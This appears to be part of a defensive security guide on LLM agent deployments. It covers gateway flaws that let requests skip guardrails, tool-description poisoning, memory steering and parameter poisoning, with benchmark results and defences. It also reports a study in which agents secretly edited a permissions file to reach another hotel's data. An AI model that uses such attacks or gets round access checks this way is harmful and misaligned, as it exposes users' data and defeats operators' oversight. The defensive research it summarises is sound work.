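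Flowise had a similar problem in the code that saves chatflows. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42863*, before version 3.1.2 a client updating a chatflow could change properties that the server should control, such as the workspace it belonged to and whether it was public. The two attacks above require a public chatflow, among other conditions. The recurrence suggests that developers should search the whole codebase for places where a request object is merged into an internal one, rather than fix one merge at a time.

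### Open WebUI and LibreChat

Open WebUI is a web interface that lets an organisation's staff use several models. An administrator can restrict a model to certain users, for example because it is expensive. Two flaws, neither of which involved merging objects, let any logged-in user bypass this restriction.

One flaw in Open WebUI came from an argument called `bypass_filter`. After checking that a user was allowed to use a model, Open WebUI sometimes called the same function again to reach an underlying base model, and set `bypass_filter` to skip a second check. That function also handled web requests, and FastAPI, the framework behind it, fills in simple arguments from the request's URL unless the developer specifies otherwise. According to GCVE's *GHSA-V6QF-75PR-P96M* (2026), any logged-in user could therefore set the argument and use a restricted model at the organisation's expense.

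Declaring fields explicitly did not prevent this flaw. The function accepted a fixed list of arguments, like an allowlist, but the list included an internal switch alongside the public parameters. Open WebUI fixed the error in version 0.8.11, a day after receiving the report. The switch is now stored in an object that only server code can fill in, so a caller's request can't change it.

The other flaw was a missing permission check in a newer Open WebUI endpoint, `/responses`. The main chat endpoint checked the user's permissions for each model, but `/responses` checked only that the user had logged in before forwarding the request to the provider. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44556* (2026), a user could request any model configured on the server. Version 0.9.0 added the missing check. This kind of error is likely when an operator adds a second API format, because each format tends to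 get its own handler and each handler needs the same checks.

LibreChat, another chat interface, had a mass assignment flaw. When a user saved an agent, extra fields in the request went into the agent's database record. NVD's *CVE-2025-7104* (2025) lists the agent's author, access level and projects among the fields a caller could overwrite. A changed author or access level stays in the database and affects later users, whereas an override in Flowise's original design lasted for one request. In the shop, the same flaw would let an employee who edits an agent's greeting also make themselves its owner.

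NVD lists all versions of LibreChat as affected and has not updated its record since publishing it. OSV's *CVE-2025-7104* (2025) lists version 0.7.9 as fixed, so it is more useful to an operator choosing a version.

### System prompts built from a caller's text

A server can reject every unexpected field and still let a customer write part of the system prompt. Suppose a shop's server inserts the name from each customer's profile into the system prompt so that the model can greet them by name. If a customer enters a paragraph of instructions as their name, those instructions reach the model with the operator's authority. The customer hasn't forged a role, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes their instructions from the operator's.

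Automated tools can now find many of these cases. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in source code, traces values from where they enter a program to where they could do harm. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced a query that reports when user input reaches a system prompt in JavaScript or TypeScript code. The release also covers more functions in the software development kits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, such as those that set instructions for a live voice session.

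GitHub's *System prompt injection* query includes an example program that adds a persona from a URL to the system prompt. One fix is to put the persona in a user message and use the system prompt to explain what the persona is for and tell the model to ignore any other instructions in it. Another is to check the persona against a short list, such as pirate, teacher and poet, and reject anything else. The query also covers user input in tool descriptions.

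The list gives stronger protection than moving text to a user message. Moving the text lowers its authority, but the protection still depends on the model respecting roles. Ye and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues found that models don't do this reliably. With a list, the customer chooses between sentences the shop has written. Some values, such as names, won't fit on a list. The shop can leave these out of the system prompt and let ordinary code add the greeting to the finished reply.

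### Templates supplied by the caller

Some inference servers, the programs that run open-weight models, accept a chat template as a request field. Researchers use this to test new formats without restarting the server. If outside callers can set the field, they can bypass every other check on the messages, because the template decides how roles become tokens. Even if the shop's server sends a correct list of messages, a caller's template could leave out the system prompt or put the customer's text between the markers of a developer message.

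vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, refuses a template in a request unless the operator has started it with an option called `--trust-request-chat-template`. That is a sensible default, though a gateway in front of the server should remove the field as well. It should treat any field of extra template arguments in the same way, since these can change what a template produces.

Templates are also small programs, with conditions and loops, so a server that runs templates from untrusted users is running their code. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from an operator's applications to many model providers, had this flaw in an endpoint for testing prompts. According to DepScope, which collects vulnerability records for software packages, the endpoint processed users' templates without a sandbox, and a crafted template could run any code inside the gateway. LiteLLM fixed the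 flaw in version 1.83.7. These were prompt templates, not chat templates, but an inference server that accepts chat templates has to guard against the same danger.

### Guardrails that a request can avoid

Operators often run guardrails in a gateway, where one configuration can cover many applications. Some gateways let each request specify which guardrails to apply. This is useful when applications have different needs, but it also lets callers leave guardrails out.

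LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes a request field that lists guardrails to run. If the operator sets `default_on` for a guardrail, it runs on every request, even when the caller names a different one or sends an empty list. Otherwise, it runs only if something selects it, such as the request or the settings of the caller's API key. An operator can therefore configure a guardrail and test it with a request that names it, even though ordinary requests never trigger it.

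Earlier LiteLLM documentation describes how a request could turn any configured guardrail on or off by name. The current enterprise version still lets a request send parameters to a guardrail, including its threshold. If a customer can set that field, a guardrail might run on every request but no longer block anything.

The table covers four LiteLLM configurations with less obvious gaps, where a request's content or route can determine whether a check runs.

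| Configuration | How a request avoids the check | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without `default_on` | It leaves out the guardrail's name | Turn on `default_on` |
| Guardrail limited to streamed replies | It asks for an ordinary reply | Keep the default, which covers both |
| Guardrail that skips system messages | It carries the text in a system message | Let only the server write system messages |
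| Pass-through endpoint | It uses a route where guardrails are off by default | Enable guardrails on that route |

If a guardrail checks only streamed replies, a request that turns off streaming also skips the guardrail. A developer might let the browser control this setting because it seems to affect only whether a reply appears word by word or all at once.

Skipping system messages avoids false alarms because, according to LiteLLM, some desktop applications send long system prompts that strict filters mistake for attacks. On Anthropic's message format, the gateway exempts only the top-level system prompt and still scans system messages within the conversation, which it treats as client input. But the exemption is safe only if the operator writes the system prompt. If the shop's server forwards a system field from the browser, the customer's text gains the authority of a system prompt and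 avoids the scan.

LiteLLM's pass-through endpoints, which forward requests in a provider's own format, do not run guardrails unless the operator enables them. This resembles Open WebUI's `/responses` endpoint, except that LiteLLM documents the behaviour. A bug can also stop guardrails from running without any warning. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's completions interface that left administrators believing their blocklist and safety filters were active when no input check ran. Operators should therefore test each route with text that the guardrail ought to block, because a guardrail can be configured and still not run.

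#### Enforcement by the cloud platform

A cloud platform can require guardrails instead of leaving the choice to each application. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, offers two ways to do this. One is a condition that AWS added to its permission system in March 2025 (AWS News, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions*, 2025). With it, a security team can make a particular guardrail mandatory for every call to a model, and a call that omits the guardrail returns an error instead of an unfiltered answer.

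AWS later let organisations apply a guardrail from outside the request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains that an organisation can attach one guardrail to all its accounts or to selected ones. Bedrock then applies it to every model call, whatever the application sends. Those accounts can add their own guardrails but can't modify the organisation's.

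The operator still has to decide how much to rely on callers. Bedrock's "Comprehensive" setting scans everything, while "Selective" scans only the parts that the caller has tagged, which saves processing when an application mixes customers' text with text it has already checked. AWS recommends Selective only for operators who trust their callers to tag the right content. The shop can reasonably trust the tags if its server adds them, but not if the browser does. The policy can also exclude particular models, so an operator should make sure that callers can't choose an excluded one.

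Central control also makes mistakes more damaging. AWS warns that a malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts that the policy covers. This is safer than continuing without the guardrail, but it would stop the shop's support agent completely. A new policy should go to a test account first.

A gateway that holds the rules for many applications is also a valuable target, and it can have mass assignment flaws too. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM stored a caller's list of permitted routes without checking it, so an ordinary user could create an API key for administrators' routes. That user could then reach another endpoint and change their own `user_role` to administrator. An administrator could presumably change the guardrails for every application behind the gateway.

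### How temperature changes the chance of an unlikely answer

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature *T* controls how far apart the probabilities are. If token *i* has the logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is:

```text
P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / [ exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … ]
```

A low temperature increases the differences between the token scores, so the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. A high temperature reduces those differences, which makes the model more likely to pick tokens with low scores.

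Suppose the model can start its reply in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and refusing scores 4 higher. At temperature *T*, the probability of complying is then 1 / (1 + exp(4/*T*)). If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Temperature | Chance of complying in one attempt | Chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts |
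|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 60% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 99.8% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the unlikely answer more than six times as likely. An attacker then has a better chance of success with eight attempts at a temperature of 2 than with 50 at a temperature of 1. Defenders who lock the temperature also need to limit repeated attempts, because an attacker who can't change the temperature can still repeat the request.

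If the model's most likely answer is instead to comply, a higher temperature makes a refusal more likely, and a temperature near zero makes compliance almost certain. No single temperature is safe for every prompt. Real replies also contain many tokens, and a high temperature can garble the later ones, so a reply that begins to comply may not produce a usable refund call.

Temperature also interacts with other sampling fields, such as top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the software applies the temperature first, as is usual. At a temperature of 1, the refusal has a probability of 98.2%, so the software discards the option to comply. At a temperature of 2, the refusal's probability falls to 88.1%, so the option to comply remains. An operator who fixes top-p but lets callers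 set the temperature could unknowingly let them remove this protection.

Some APIs also accept a bias that the software adds to a token's logit. In the example, a bias of 4 in favour of complying would close the gap and raise the probability of complying to 50% at any temperature. Outside callers have little legitimate need for this field.

### Evidence on sampling and safety

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested 11 open-weight models from families such as Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon. They removed the system prompt and varied three sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k) without changing the wording of the harmful requests. By their measure, the share of harmful answers could rise from 0% to more than 95%. Training a model on answers sampled under many settings reduced the effect.

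Developers have long since replaced the models tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Huang and colleagues also looked for the most harmful answer across many settings, so their results combine the effect of changing the settings with the effect of trying many times. The arithmetic above shows how large the effect of repeated tries can be on its own.

More recent attack studies use repeated attempts. Russinovich and Salem made five attempts per task, and Edelman and colleagues used eight runs in their detector test. If an attack works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once, and so count as successful, in 41% of cases with five attempts and 57% with eight. These success rates are relevant to an attacker who can retry without consequences, but they overstate the risk where each attempt leaves a trace and the operator blocks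 the account after two or three. Neither study isolates the effect of temperature, so neither shows how much a caller would gain today by changing it.

GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's API don't let callers set the temperature. Inference servers for open-weight models generally accept the full range of sampling fields, so operators of those models don't have this protection. Neither does a gateway that sends some requests to hosted models and others to open-weight ones, because if it forwards the temperature, one model may reject the field while another applies it.

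The effort level, which Anthropic's API offers instead, needs similar care because it affects the cost and may affect how well the model detects an attack. If the shop lets customers choose between a quick and a thorough answer, its server should translate each choice into a setting the shop has tested.

### Building the request from an allowlist

The remedy for all of these flaws is to stop passing the caller's request along. The server should read a few named values from it and then write a new request for the model provider. For the refund agent, the design could look like this:

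```text
Accept from the browser:
  message           text, at most 4,000 characters
  language          "English", "Spanish" or "French"
  answer_style      "quick" or "thorough"
  conversation_id   must belong to the logged-in customer

Reject the request if it contains any other field.

Write the request to the provider:
  model               fixed by the server
  system prompt       fixed text, plus a prepared sentence for the language
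  history             from the server's own records
  newest message      role "user", content from message
  tools, tool_choice  fixed by the server
  effort              a tested value for the chosen answer_style
  max_output_tokens   fixed by the server
  guardrails          fixed by the server or gateway
```

The browser's fields can differ from the provider's. For example, a customer chooses "thorough", and the server translates that into settings for a particular model. This keeps the provider's field names out of the public interface and lets the shop change models without exposing a new field to customers.

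The server should check types as well as names. Otherwise, a caller can replace a text `message` with a list of content blocks containing a forged tool call, as trackr.live found in code for AgentCore Runtime. The server should also check names and types inside nested objects, because an allowlist that accepts an `options` field without checking its contents has the same weakness as a merge.

Numeric fields need an allowed range. If the shop runs an open-weight model and has a reason to let callers adjust the temperature, it might accept values from 0 to 0.7. It can then reject a value of 2 or replace it with 0.7. Rejecting the value makes debugging easier and leaves a clear log entry, while replacing it keeps older versions of an app working. Unknown fields can likewise be rejected or ignored. Open WebUI now ignores `bypass_filter` in a URL, which is safe, but an operator who rejects unknown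 fields can also see in the log that somebody is trying them.

The server should explicitly set every parameter that matters, even where the provider's default is acceptable, because defaults can differ between models or change after an update. Explicit values also make it easier to compare the requests the server sends with those it should send.

Internal switches belong where no request can reach them. The patched version of Open WebUI keeps its switch in memory that only server code can write. A separate internal function would also work, as long as the web framework does not expose its arguments.

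Developers can test the whole arrangement with one property. If two requests contain the same accepted values, the server must send the provider the same request for both, whatever else they contain. Written as a formula, with *f* as the server's code, *c* as the caller's request and *c*|*A* as the part of it on the allowlist:

```text
f(c) = f(c|A)      for every request c that the server accepts
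```

A server that rejects unknown fields meets this requirement automatically, because it accepts only requests whose fields are all on the list. If a server ignores unknown fields instead, developers can write an automated test that adds each field in the provider's documentation to an ordinary request, one at a time, and checks that the outgoing request does not change. They should run the test against every endpoint, including pass-through routes and older API formats, and repeat it whenever the provider adds a field. Such a test would probably have detected Flowise's two ungated merges if it had also compared the internal conversation object, where the caller's extra properties appeared even with overrides switched off.

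## Redirecting tool calls through definitions and arguments

If the server builds each request itself, a customer can't set the model, the system prompt or the tool list. But the model still chooses which tool to call and fills in many of the arguments, and an attacker can influence both. The model itself makes the resulting tool call, unlike forged calls, which bypass it.

An attacker could redirect the refund agent's tool calls at three points. An outside supplier could write a tool definition that misleads the model about how refunds work. A preference stored in the agent's memory could make it select the refund tool before looking up the order. A gift message could supply the account that receives the money.

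### Definitions from a caller

If the shop's server copies the `tools` field from the browser, a customer can reword the refund tool's description so that it seems to cover every complaint. The customer could also add a definition for a function in the shop's code that the shop never gave this agent, such as one that issues gift cards. A runtime that finds functions by name alone would run that function if the model called it. The runtime should check every tool call against the shop's own list of tools for that agent, even if the server already ignores the field.

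An invented tool can leak information even when no code exists to run it, because the model writes the arguments before any code runs. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, typed fake function definitions into ordinary user messages, with a parameter meant to hold the system prompt. GPT-4o did not make a real tool call, but its reply contained a call written as text, including the system prompt and the definition of a genuine banking tool. Models from Qwen and DeepSeek tried to call the fake function.

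The researchers, from HiddenLayer, also extracted built-in system prompts from the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps and the coding tool Cursor. They published demonstrations but no success rates, and the models they tested are more than a year old. Still, the attack needed no access to the `tools` field, so operators should not put secrets in a system prompt or tool definition.

### Definitions from an outside server

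The courier controls the definition of the parcel-tracking tool that it supplies to the shop through MCP. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the security company Invariant Labs identified several ways to abuse this control. A supplier can hide instructions in the tool's description or change the definition after the operator has approved it (a "rug pull"). In tool shadowing, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another.

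Shadowing can work even if the courier's tool never runs. The tool's description could state that refunds on tracked parcels must go to a particular account, and the model might then enter that account when it calls the shop's own refund tool. The shop's log would show a call to a trusted tool and no call to the courier's.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks from a hostile server succeed. They made 405 hostile tools by altering working ones and ran 2,000 attack cases on ten models. The attacker controlled everything about the hostile tools but could not change the model or the user's request. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the 12 attack types.

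| What the hostile tool does | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an instruction to its description | 20.21 | 0.00–66.89 |
| Asks for a parameter its job does not need | 76.50 | 36.25–98.75 |
| Returns a result that claims to come from the user | 45.69 | 0.33–91.80 |
| Returns a false error with instructions for fixing it | 39.21 | 1.31–85.25 |
| Praises itself, then asks for an unneeded parameter | 42.50 | 5.00–86.25 |
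| Copies another tool's name, then returns a false error | 14.62 | 0.00–35.00 |

The ranges are more useful than the averages because a model's resistance can vary widely between attacks. GPT-5 almost never treated a tool result as coming from the user when it was presented that way, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.85% of the time and supplied unneeded parameters 98.75% of the time. An operator who tests only for malicious tool results could therefore badly misjudge a model's resistance.

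The figure for unneeded parameters should be read with caution because, in Zhang and colleagues' example, the tool asks for the name of the underlying model, which an agent has little reason to protect. A model might be less likely to disclose a customer's home address. But the courier could plausibly ask for an address or phone number along with the parcel number, and a model cannot reliably tell whether the courier needs it.

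#### Descriptions compared with results

An attack may work better in a tool's description than in its output. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) tested ten open-weight models, five of which had been trained specifically to use tools. Those five followed the attacker's instruction 53.3% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time when it was in a tool's output. For the other five, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%.

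The description attacks succeeded when the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments; the poisoned tool itself never ran. With the malicious text removed and the same tools in place, the model never made the attacker's call. When the poisoned description was presented as a catalogue entry for a tool the model could not call, the attack still worked about a quarter of the time. An operator who disables a suspicious tool should therefore also remove its description from the request.

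Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool outputs as data. The difference was in the same direction in nine of the ten models, but its size is less certain because the rates come from separate sets of 50 description cases and 24 output cases. Differences between the cases could explain some of the gap.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the test. Syed and Yasaei ran their models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned descriptions built on real MCP servers. Attack success rates ranged from 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16% to 73% on their own cases. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the original MCPTox tests, which used different agents, reached 72.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini. These results show that poisoned descriptions can work on many models, but they don't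 give a rate that an operator could apply to its own agent.

#### Controlling the definitions

To prevent rug pulls, the shop can save the courier's definition when it approves the tool and compare it with the current one at every connection. If anything has changed, the runtime should stop offering the tool until someone has reviewed the new text. The shop could also discard the courier's description and write its own, since the model only needs to know when to use the tool and what to send it.

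*TRUSTDESC* (2026) automates the rewriting by generating a description from the tool's code. This requires access to the code, which a courier running its own server might not provide. Even if it did, the shop could not easily confirm that the server was running the same version.

Automatic scanning of descriptions is less reliable. A scanner can flag any description that mentions another tool, but *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) points out that many such mentions are harmless, as when a tool requires a separate verification step. A malicious description can also influence other tools without naming them. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that looks for risky tool interactions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 56.50% to 48.91%.

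### Steering the choice of tool

An attacker who adds a hostile tool still has to get the model to choose it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools added while an agent was running, and three models never called an added tool with a neutral name and description. Attackers therefore write descriptions that match likely requests or praise the tool as the best available.

An attacker can also influence which tools an agent chooses through its memory, without changing any tool definition. Many agents store users' preferences and retrieve them in later sessions. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only talk to the agent normally and gets it to store a preference about tools, such as always using a particular one. The attack counts as successful only if the agent later retrieves the preference and, as a result, changes which tools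 it uses in an ordinary task.

The study used 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, with a safe and a risky version of each tool. It tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, clearing the conversation after storing the preference and before giving the later task. The malicious preference made the agent use the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of cases. Preferences about the order of tools made the agent break a required sequence in 52.8% to 69.4% of cases. Neither happened when there was no stored preference or a harmless one.

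The system prompt in the initial set-up helped the attacker by telling the agent to give stored preferences priority over its default guidelines. But when Xu and colleagues removed that instruction, the agent still chose the risky tool at least 94.4% of the time. Labelling the tool as harmful did not prevent the attack, and the attack still succeeded at least 91.7% of the time when the malicious preference was mixed in with 100 harmless records.

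Summarising conversations before storing them helped more, lowering the attack's success rate to between 61.1% and 63.9%, because some summaries left out the malicious preference. The attack succeeded every time the preference reached memory.

Xu and colleagues also tried storing the operator's rules separately from users' preferences and telling the model that the rules took priority. The results varied widely:

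| Risky tool used, % | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, one shared memory | 100 | 97.2 | 100 |
| LangChain, separate memories and priority rule | 8.3 | 2.8 | 63.9 |
| LlamaIndex, one shared memory | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| LlamaIndex, separate memories and priority rule | 5.6 | 58.3 | 100 |

In the failures, the model had often received both the rule and the preference but followed the preference. Separate storage preserves who wrote each entry, but the model still has to act on that information.

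A customer might get the refund agent to remember that it should issue refunds before checking orders. The shop can make this harmless by having the refund function look up the order itself and refuse the refund if the order doesn't qualify, regardless of the sequence in which the model calls the tools.

### Parameter poisoning

Even when the model selects the right tool for the right reason, an attacker can change what the tool does by supplying one of its arguments. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) calls this parameter poisoning. In its threat model, the attacker can write content that the agent reads during a normal task, such as an email, a review or the note on a bank transfer. The attacker may know the user's task and the tools' public definitions, but can't change the user's request, the system prompt, the tools or protected records. The attack succeeds if the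 agent executes a tool call containing the value the attacker wanted.

Suppose the refund tool takes the destination account as an argument. The customer asks for a refund, and the order record contains both the original payment method and a gift message naming a different account. If the agent uses the account in the gift message, it still issues the refund the customer asked for. The attack therefore evades the same defences as the agent data injection that Choi and colleagues studied, but the false value does not have to imitate a trusted field.

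#### How AuthorityFlow checks an argument

Wang and colleagues' defence, AuthorityFlow, sits between the model and the tools. It divides each tool result by who can write each part, then uses the user's request to decide which parts may supply which facts. For the refund, the payment record may supply the destination, but the gift message may not. If the user had asked the agent to print the gift message on a card, the message would be the right source for the card's text.

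AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines any argument, so an injected claim cannot change them afterwards. When the model proposes a tool call, AuthorityFlow traces each important argument back to the facts and text behind it, then applies two tests:

```text
accept a fact      =  the evidence supports it
                      AND every source of that evidence may determine it

accept an argument =  accept every fact behind it
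run the tool call  =  accept every important argument
```

The account in the gift message passes the first test because the message names it, but fails the second, so AuthorityFlow blocks the refund.

#### Results on FactAuthBench

To test the defence, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, which extends AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but only one contains the attacker's text. The table compares AuthorityFlow with three other defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text for the model, DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan and a set of constraints, and CaMeL derives the plan from the user's request and tracks where data can go. The "Tasks" column gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

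| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: attacks | Qwen3.6-27B: tasks | GPT-4o: attacks | GPT-4o: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06 | 90.28 | 57.64 | 81.94 |
| Spotlighting | 69.44 | 92.36 | 59.72 | 84.72 |
| DRIFT | 39.58 | 86.11 | 37.50 | 79.86 |
| CaMeL | 0.69 | 43.75 | 2.08 | 39.58 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03 | 82.64 | 5.56 | 73.61 |

AuthorityFlow reduced successful attacks from 134 to 13 out of 144 on Qwen3.6-27B, and completed tasks from 130 to 119. CaMeL allowed only one attack but completed only 63 tasks. Thirteen successful attacks may still be too many for an agent that makes payments, but for one that books meeting rooms, losing half the completed tasks would probably be worse.

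AuthorityFlow usually stops an attacked task instead of completing it correctly. On Qwen3.6-27B, the agent completed 27.08% of user tasks when an attack was present. Adding a step that proposes a corrected argument and checks it again raised the completion rate to 58.33%, with no change in attack success.

The permissions have to depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced task-dependent permissions with a fixed trust level for each source, attack success barely changed, at 7.64%, but ordinary task completion dropped to 59.72%. When they removed the check on sources and kept only the check on evidence, attacks succeeded 62.50% of the time.

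AuthorityFlow's main weakness is that it relies on another language model to make these judgements. When Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3.6-27B in that role, attack success rose to 24.31% and task completion fell to 62.50%. Wang and colleagues did not report tests against attackers who write their text to deceive the checking model, so the 9.03% figure may not hold against such attackers.

### Two security settings left to the model

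The model should never supply certain arguments, so there is no need to judge their source. AWS published two examples in the summer of 2026, both in Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for the Strands Agents framework.

AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) concerns three tools that store an agent's memories. In systems shared by several customer organisations, or tenants, the tools separated each tenant's memories only by a value called a namespace, which the tools' schemas let the model fill in. A logged-in user could write a prompt that made the model enter another tenant's namespace, then read, change or delete that tenant's memories.

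The user could also add false memories. An attacker could therefore plant a preference about tools in another tenant's agent, which makes the attack that Xu and colleagues studied more serious. Two of the tools also exposed their database connection settings, so a prompt could redirect the memory to a database the attacker chose. Version 0.8.3 fixed the flaw. AWS advised operators who could not upgrade to use these tools only where every request belongs to one fixed namespace.

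In AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the operator had a sensible check in place and the model could get around it. The package's HTTP tool can attach a credential to a web request, and the operator can list the hostnames allowed to receive it. But the schema also had a setting for a proxy, an intermediate server that forwards the request. An attacker could plant text in a web page that led the model to choose the attacker's proxy, and the following would happen:

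1. The model requests an address on an approved host and sets the attacker's proxy.
2. The tool checks the hostname in the address and finds it on the list.
3. The tool attaches the credential.
4. The request goes to the proxy first, where the attacker can read the credential.

The check covered the request's final destination but not the proxy it went through first. Version 0.8.2 fixed the flaw, and AWS recommended replacing any credential that an operator had configured this way, even without signs of theft. As a workaround, AWS suggested setting proxies in environment variables, outside the tool.

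### Taking identity, tenant and destination from the session

The design rule that follows extends OpenAI's advice about arguments the application already knows, such as the order number. Identity, tenant and destination should also stay out of the tool's schema, and the server should supply them from the authenticated session. For the refund agent, the arguments could be divided as follows:

| Value | Where the refund function gets it | In the model's schema? |
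|---|---|---|
| Customer | The login session | No |
| Order | The customer's selection from their own orders | No |
| Destination account | The payment record for that order | No |
| Database, proxy and credentials | The server's configuration | No |
| Amount | The model's proposal, up to the price paid | Yes |
| Reason | The model's summary of the complaint | Yes |

Many developers would instead let the model name the customer and check that the session has permission. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain why this is too weak for an agent. The check limits the model to everything the credential allows, which may be far more than the current task needs:

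```text
Model names the tenant, server checks it:  records of every tenant the credential covers
Session fixes the tenant:                  records of that tenant only
```

Baig and colleagues tested the difference on a hotel management system run by their own organisation. An agent had a credential for three hotels and was working on one. In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures as part of a plausible comparison. The researchers ran this request with three versions of the tool:

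| Version of the tool | Trials | Trials that exposed another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the hotel, server checks the credential | 41 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction not to access other hotels | 33 | 0 |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 0 through the tool, 12 by another route |

With the first version, the server granted all 26 attempts to read another hotel's data. In the other 15 trials, three GPT-5.6 models made no attempt. Adding the instruction reduced Claude Opus 5's exposures from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. But no exposures in 33 trials is still compatible with a true exposure rate of up to 10%, and the instruction only works while the model follows it.

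In other trials, where a user's message imitated a system directive, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accessed the other hotel in all 18 trials, while Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did. An operator who relies on the model to refuse could lose that protection by switching models.

With the parameter removed, the tool never accepted a request for another hotel. The 12 exposures happened because the test stored the agent's permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and some agents could run commands on the same machine. Seven agents edited the file and five created a new one, all without telling the user. Eleven of the 12 agents used Gemini and one used GPT-5.4-mini.

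The session value therefore has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or carry a signature the agent can't forge. The hotel system's production server uses signed credentials, and it rejected all seven attempts by Baig and colleagues to use missing, altered or forged ones. They did not test whether it accepted a valid credential.

If a support employee can see every customer's orders, a signed credential for that employee still covers all of them, so the server should bind the session to the customer whose ticket is open. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which restricts an agent to the hotels its credential covers but not always to the hotel it is working on. Their study covers only one company's system, but the argument for removing the parameter does not depend on the success rates.

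### Arguments that must come from untrusted content

Some arguments can't come from the session because the information exists only in something a stranger wrote. To pay a new supplier's invoice, the shop's agent has to take the account number from the invoice. To send a replacement kettle to a new address, it has to take the address from the customer's email. Removing these arguments from the schema would make the tools useless.

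The shop can still limit the damage from a false value. It could compare a supplier's account number with one obtained by phone, or have an employee approve a new address after seeing which email it came from. The approval request should show the original text, not only the agent's summary.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system that gives each argument a role and a list of permitted origins, then checks them as the agent works. Given perfect information about where every value came from, PACT blocked every attack in its diagnostic tests and completed every task. In AgentDojo, where it had to work out the origins itself, it blocked every attack on the three strongest of five models, but those agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. Enforcing the rules therefore seems easier than writing them and tracing values correctly.

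Checking origins also can't show whether a permitted source is telling the truth. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that agents must read untrusted data to make decisions, and that current defences protect those decisions poorly. For example, a customer is the proper source for a description of a broken kettle. If the customer lies and the kettle works, the agent can still issue a refund to the right person, for the right order and to the right account.

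## Requests that consume unbounded tokens, time and money

Checks on a refund's arguments do not limit how much work the agent does before it issues the refund. An attacker can make the agent read, reason and call tools far more than the task requires, while leaving the result correct. The shop then pays a larger bill, and if it runs its own model, other customers wait longer. Researchers call an attack that runs up the bill "denial of wallet".

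The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, covers these requests in two entries. *API4:2023 Unrestricted Resource Consumption* applies to all APIs. It warns that an attack takes only simple requests, and that some APIs use an outside service that charges for every request, for example to send a text message. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies to LLM applications that let users run the model excessively and without control. The risk was tenth on the 2025 list, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* puts it sixth on the 2026 list.

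### What multiplies the cost of a request

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, so an agent's task costs roughly:

```text
cost = sum over all steps of:
         input tokens × input price
       + completions × output tokens per completion × output price
```

A completion is one answer to a request, and some APIs let the caller ask for several at once. The table's middle column assumes that the shop's server forwards the caller's fields without checking them.

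| Multiplier | Can the caller set it directly? | Can injected text affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Yes | It can't raise the limit but can make the model use all of it |
| Number of completions | Yes, where the API offers it | No |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | It can't change the setting but can give the model more to reason about |
| Model choice | Yes | Only if software chooses the model after reading the text |
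| Context length | Yes, with a long message or history | Yes, through long documents and tool results |
| Number of agent steps | Only if the server exposes a step limit | Yes, by giving the model reasons to call more tools |

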